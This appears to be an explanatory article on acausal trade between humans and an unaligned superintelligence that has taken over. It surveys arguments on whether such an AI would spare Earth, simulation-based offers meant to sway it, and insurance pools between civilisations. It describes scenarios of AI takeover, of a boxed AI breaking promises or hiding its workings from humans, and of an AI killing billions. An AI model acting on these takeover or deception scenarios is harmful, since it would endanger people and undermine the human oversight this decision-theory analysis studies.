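The weight w depends on why humans lost. If they were unlucky, for instance because a random fault hid the one test result that would have warned them, then worlds where they noticed the warning were possible. Under the many-worlds interpretation, those worlds are also real branches, and an AI that cares about paperclips in them has an actual partner. If there is only one world, the partner is non-actual, and the AI needs ordinary updatelessness to take the deal.

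But humans may have lost because their methods could never have worked. Alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, may be hard for reasons as fixed as the digits of pi. People who had not worked this out could reasonably have given their methods an even chance of success. Yet a world where those methods succeed would be logically impossible, and an AI that updates on mathematical facts gives it no weight.

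The two kinds of uncertainty can be combined. Suppose that, before anyone knew, alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, humans keep control in 95 per cent of possible worlds, and if it is hard, in one in a million. The AI takes over and works out that it was hard:

| How the AI reasons | Weight of human-controlled worlds | Return needed for 0.1% | Most that humans could buy with everything they had |
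|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on everything, with one real world | 0 | No return is enough | Nothing |
| Updates on mathematics only | 0.000001 | 1,000 times all they would have | About a millionth |
| Is logically updateless | 0.475 | 0.11% | About 90% |

For an AI that updates on mathematics only, losing the "easy" worlds reduces what humans could get in trade by a factor of almost a million. This might not matter much for survival, because a millionth of the reachable universe still contains an enormous number of stars. Humans could offer enough to save the Earth unless random events had almost no chance of turning out in their favor.

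### Soares's objections

In 2022 Nate Soares, one of the developers of functional decision theory, argued that people should not expect such kindness from an AI that reasons this way, because it cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He imagined a being, Omicron, who puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another regardless of what she expects the agent to do. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes both boxes. It also defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

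Soares applied this to an AI that humans have locked up and could release in return for half the universe. The situation resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with humans as the driver, except that they are bad at telling whether the AI will keep its word. Suppose they think there is an even chance that it will, decide that a quarter of the universe in expectation is good enough, and let it out. They would have made the same decision about an AI that planned to keep everything, so r is 0, and breaking the promise gets the AI twice as many paperclips.

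For a trade to work, the humans' decision has to depend on what *this particular* AI would do. It is not enough that they are generally more likely to approve of trustworthy AIs than treacherous ones. An AI could also hide some of its workings from humans but not from more capable partners, and cooperate only with those who could see everything. Soares thought that if humans understood an alien mind well enough to rule this out, they could probably build an AI that gave them what they wanted without a trade.

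Even humans who could make the trade would face competition. A rival team's AI might ask for less, and the AI in the box might prefer to trade with that one. Friendly civilisations elsewhere would not help much either, because they could bring about more flourishing lives in worlds that already had friendly AIs than in a world where they had to compensate a paperclip maximizer for making room.

Humans might instead promise to run copies of the AI later and reward them for good behaviour, so that the AI could not tell whether it was one of the copies. If it gave humans half the universe and they spent 1 per cent of the universe on paperclips, it would end up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything. If humans vowed to make the copies suffer for bad behaviour, they would be making a threat, and an AI that gave in to threats would invite more of them, as in a commitment race. Soares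 also pointed out that humans would have to carry out the threat even after seeing that it had failed.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence has no practical reason to spend a substantial fraction of the universe on humans, because nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

An AI would give up much less by leaving humans a single star system than by leaving them half the universe. Soares estimated that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources. If q is the probability that humans would have kept the AI locked up had it planned to leave them nothing, giving them a star system is worthwhile when q is above 10⁻²⁴. Soares thought a superintelligence could become confident that q was lower, for example by finding that humans had looked in entirely the wrong place.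 He estimated that this would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, but the figure should be about 80, since 10²⁴ is close to 2⁸⁰.

The share given for one star looks too small. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that three galaxies pass out of reach every year, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. That puts about 15 billion galaxies within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, one star is about 7 × 10⁻²² of the total, which corresponds to 70 coin tosses. With this correction, giving up a star would be several hundred times as great a loss to the AI, but a difference of ten coin tosses hardly affects Soares's argument.

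### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi agreed that many schemes of this kind fail, but proposed one that he thought Soares had not answered. Under his scheme, humans who build an aligned AI should use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build AI. The simulations should be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If the simulated AI takes over but binds itself never to harm the people of Earth, the humans give it ten planets in the real universe. It must bind itself before it becomes capable enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

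A paperclip maximizer that spares the Earth loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in such a simulation. If it thinks the probability of being in a simulation is z, it should therefore spare the Earth when 10z > 1 − z, or z > 1/11. Matolcsi would usually let even an uncooperative AI keep running on a computer somewhere, partly so that the offer would not be a threat.

This avoids several of Soares's objections. Humans decide whether to keep their side of the deal after they have won, when superintelligent help lets them check what an AI would do, so r could be close to 1. They offer more than they ask for, and they ask only to be left alone, which is easier for an AI to understand than a request to fill half the universe with whatever humans value.

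The AI does not need to be updateless to accept, because while it cannot tell whether its world is simulated, it faces ordinary uncertainty about where it is. But an AI that updates has to bind itself during this period, since it would want its planet back once it knew that its world was real. Similarly, the agent in Slepnev's successor argument writes the program P before it can calculate the digit.

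Some readers thought the simulations added nothing, because an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips should treat a million simulations that yield ten planets each like a single accurate prediction that yields ten million planets. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI, but he was not confident that the first AI to take over would reason so well. An AI that reasoned more like a causal decision theorist might respond to the simulations and ignore the rest of the argument.

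Another reader pointed out that an AI that wins can run simulations too. Suppose humans win in 1 per cent of worlds and run a million simulations in each. If the AI runs a million in each of the other 99 per cent, only one simulated AI in a hundred will be in a human simulation, and a young AI can safely ignore the humans. The reader concluded that simulations could not get humans more than ordinary bargaining would, which is a share roughly in proportion to their chance of winning. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humans as well as run simulations, and that humans would give up much more than a planet in exchange for the Earth.

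The AI's main loss from sparing the Earth may be time, if it would otherwise turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. Allowing for alien civilisations that might claim distant regions first, Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of what it could reach. At w = 0.1 and r = 1, humans would have to return nine parts in a hundred million. He thought enough people would willingly contribute to bring the total to about ten parts in a hundred million.

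### Would the winners pay?

Wei Dai doubted that anybody alive today could bind the humans who would have to keep Matolcsi's promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might keep the vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai replied that this would seem a much larger sacrifice to future utilitarians who valued every additional planet as much as the last.

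The AI does not need to be certain of a reward. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that humans who won would reward an AI that spared the Earth, and no chance that they would reward one that didn't, then r is 0.5 and the reward needed to persuade it doubles. But the winners face the same question as an agent that meets Omega after the coin lands tails. If there is only one real world, they know that the people their reward is meant to save do not exist. They will give the reward only if they are updateless or committed to it in advance.

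Anthony DiGiovanni, another participant in the same discussion, rejected updatelessness because he cared only about the real world. Dai was puzzled that someone with this view would ever want to bind his later self, who will know more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives.

Soares raised the further problem that different AIs would want different things. The winners might not know whether to make paperclips or gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggested that they use a quantum random device to choose which AI to pay, with each type's chance equal to its share of the worlds that humans lost. If paperclip maximizers control a fraction v of the lost worlds, they are also paid in a fraction v of the won ones:

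**w × v × r × x > (1 − w) × v × s**

The v cancels, so the trade takes the same amount of resources however many types of AI there might have been. This answers an objection that humans would not have enough resources to trade with all 2¹⁰⁰ AIs that 100 bits could describe. The solution works only if the winners' random choices match the true distribution fairly well.

### How narrow the winning branches might be

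Soares's main objection in the discussion was that humans might have very little to offer in trade. A 20 per cent credence that humans will succeed does not imply that they succeed in 20 per cent of quantum branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain, even though nobody knows which way. If humans were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, w would be 2⁻⁷⁵, and all the resources in the winning branches would trade for a share of about 3 × 10⁻²³, or roughly a twenty-fifth of a star by Ord's figures.

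Matolcsi thought the relevant worlds should include ones that diverged from ours much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago. Soares saw a trade-off in going back further. Branches that split off very recently contain people who care about us in particular, but hardly any of those branches win. Branches that split off long ago may include more winners, but those winners have many other lost populations to rescue.

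Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, also argued that Soares's choice of career implied better odds. Which people are born depends partly on quantum events. Greenblatt supposed that all of Soares's work reduced the probability of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion. A quantum event that determined whether someone like him was born would then change the odds by about 2⁻³³, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. If chance made less difference than that, Matolcsi said, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

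Soares replied that people can reasonably work towards an outcome that is already determined, as long as they don't know what it is. He was fairly confident that 75 coin tosses would have been enough 50 years earlier, when they could have changed who was born, but much less sure that they would have been enough in the last few years.

Both sides can be right if they are averaging over different sets of cases. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that alignment is exactly hard enough for Soares's work to matter, and that his work reduces the risk by one in ten thousand in that case and makes no difference in any other. His work then reduces the overall risk by one in ten billion, which may be a good enough reason to do it. But an AI that has taken over and worked out that alignment was far harder than this can drop the favourable case, so its w may be below 2⁻⁷⁵. A logically updateless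 AI would keep that case, along with any in which alignment was easy.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt proposed a wider pool of partners. Many species across the universe or multiverse may build AI without knowing whether they can control it. Each could agree to spend a thousandth of its resources on rescuing those that fail if it succeeds in controlling its own AI. Even if only one in a thousand succeeds, the pool provides about a millionth of a civilisation's resources for each one that fails. This is a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss from a year's delay.

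Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. The other members can see that he is a bad risk, so he has to rely on charity. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. He imagined civilisations that each put their risk at 50 per cent, but could find out by thinking whether it was close to 0 or 100 per cent. All of them would want to agree to insure each other before they thought about it. Greenblatt compared this to counterfactual mugging with the 20th digit of pi.

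On this comparison, the pool depends on logical updatelessness. After enough thought, a competent civilisation knows that it was never in danger, but it must still contribute because it once did not know this. If it updates on this logical fact, it will leave the pool. Soares did not think commitments were needed here. He expected some competent civilisations to look for places where their own history could have gone wrong and give up resources to rescue the people there. He saw no similar reason for them to rescue a species that was never close to succeeding.

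The pool can also work without logical updatelessness if civilisations do not all fail together. The title of a 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's is a question about whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue others. Suppose there are ten methods of alignment, exactly one of which works, and the most promising has a 30 per cent chance of being the right one. If every civilisation uses it, there is a 70 per cent chance that they all fail and nobody is left to trade on behalf of the others. If each civilisation instead chooses a method with a quantum random device, about a tenth of them succeed whichever method is right, and they can then trade for a small share for the rest. Randomising turns a logical coin into an ordinary one, but it lowers the expected proportion of civilisations that win outright from 30 to 10 per cent, so someone who values resources linearly should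 not do it.

Soares conceded two points when he and Matolcsi eventually tried to agree on the terms of a bet. First, simulators might not need to cover a much wider range of worlds than physics actually produces. They could even wait until a real alien species was about to launch an AI and make their offer to that AI. Second, if the simulations were convincing, an AI should accept the offer even if the simulators had to cover a much wider range. Soares still thought it would be very hard in practice to convince a superintelligence that its world might be a simulation. If that cannot be done, most of the hope depends on aliens who deal with real AIs.

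The concession weakens the claim that an unaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone, which Matolcsi had set out to dispute. But such an AI still wouldn't be safe. He accepted that it might kill billions of people while taking over, because ten planets are worth very little compared with a better chance of controlling the universe. The AI might also not take the argument seriously. Even if it spared them, humans would lose nearly everything else they could have had.

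### Should humans repay alien goals?

Humans who accept this trade have to keep their side of it if they win, by spending some of their resources on the goals of AIs that would have spared them in return. They should not do this for an AI that would have spared them anyway, or for one that would have killed them regardless, because it would not change what happens in the worlds where humans lose.

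The difference between chance and logic matters here too. Suppose that humans succeed and then discover that alignment was too easy to fail at. The worlds in which a paperclip maximizer spared them are then logically impossible, and giving up resources on its behalf is like bargaining on behalf of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. Humans who would refuse to do so cannot expect an AI to spare them if it has discovered that they could never have succeeded.

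Some alien goals are also repugnant. Matolcsi would not give ten planets to an AI that would fill them with cruelty, but he would look for a substitute that both sides could accept. An AI that loved fox-hunting, for example, might get 30 planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that cannot feel. If no substitute was good enough, the AI would have no reason to spare the Earth.

One reader of the post argued that if humans expect an AI to respect what they would have wanted had humans won, they should likewise respect what the descendants of crows, whales or Neanderthals would have wanted. The reader imagined the odds as seen from the Triassic period, when relatives of the crocodile might have had a 20 per cent chance of producing a civilisation with a friendly AI, and humans 0.01 per cent. With those odds, humans could give up 1 per cent of their resources for the sake of crocodiles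 and gain overall if the crocodile civilisation gave up more than 0.0005 per cent of its resources in return.

Matolcsi doubted that such civilisations would care much about their less intelligent relatives, as humans care little more about baboons than about hippos. Many people alive today fear for their families and want a deal, whereas no crow 50 million years ago hoped that its descendants would make one. That lowers r. The weights are also a problem, because how much humans owe to alien goals depends on when they fix their prior. A prior fixed in the Triassic makes the crocodiles' prospects two thousand times better than ours, while one fixed at any time in recorded history makes them practically nil.

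### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He guessed that unaligned AIs might preserve about 25 per cent of the value that humans would lose by failing at alignment. But he was very unsure, and thought further reflection could lower the figure to 0 or raise it above 90 per cent.

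Christiano distinguished between whether an AI's welfare matters and whether its choices would make the universe better. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still do nothing worthwhile with the universe's resources. He thought people were too quick to compare AIs to children, when AIs might turn out more like an automated company that maximises profit for ever. An AI that had learned to seem sympathetic could easily mislead people.

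Christiano did find one kind of alien successor attractive. A civilisation could simulate the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear, then give them control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and each would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and take others, so he would test the simulated beings first and release only those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, finding a suitable one would take about ten times as many simulations.

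Christiano thought this would appeal to followers of UDT and perhaps also to causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist cannot be sure that she is the one running the test. She may be inside somebody else's simulation, where agreeing to release others would get her released. This works only if the test can distinguish real willingness from pretence. One reader added that the simulated beings must check their successors as well as be generous. If they would hand their own world to anyone, releasing them is hardly better than handing ours to a random civilisation.

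Dai asked whether Christiano's appeal to the golden rule might count the same intuition twice. A successor could be directly good, because humans would value what it did with the universe. It could also be indirectly good, because handing over control here makes it more likely that humans get control elsewhere. Let v be the direct value of the successor's future, where 1 is the value of a future with an aligned AI. Let r be the increase in the probability that another civilisation hands an equally large world to humans. Ignoring the cost of the simulations, handing over control beats Christiano's gamble if

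**v + r > 0.9**

With v and r both at 0.5, the total is 1 and humans should hand over control. But if v was set at 0.5 only because of a feeling that one should treat others as one would like to be treated, r may already measure that feeling. Without the double counting, the total is 0.5 and humans should take the gamble. Christiano accepted that a decision-theoretic explanation of the golden rule would partly remove the evidence the rule gives about values. He thought the intuition came before any clear separation between decision theory and values.

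*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which responds to Christiano, argues that people set v too low because they picture every unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer. An AI trained on human writing might have much less alien goals, and it might be conscious. Those would be reasons to value its future directly, whatever it would have done for humans in another world.

For an actual paperclip maximizer, v is close to 0, so r would have to be above 0.9. It might qualify in principle, since Christiano's test concerns what an agent would do for others rather than what it likes. But the humans deciding whether to release it would not yet have the superintelligent help that Matolcsi's winners could use to check its intentions. Christiano preferred to build an aligned AI where possible, because humans could then take their time deciding what they owe agents with alien goals, whereas handing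 over the universe would be irreversible.
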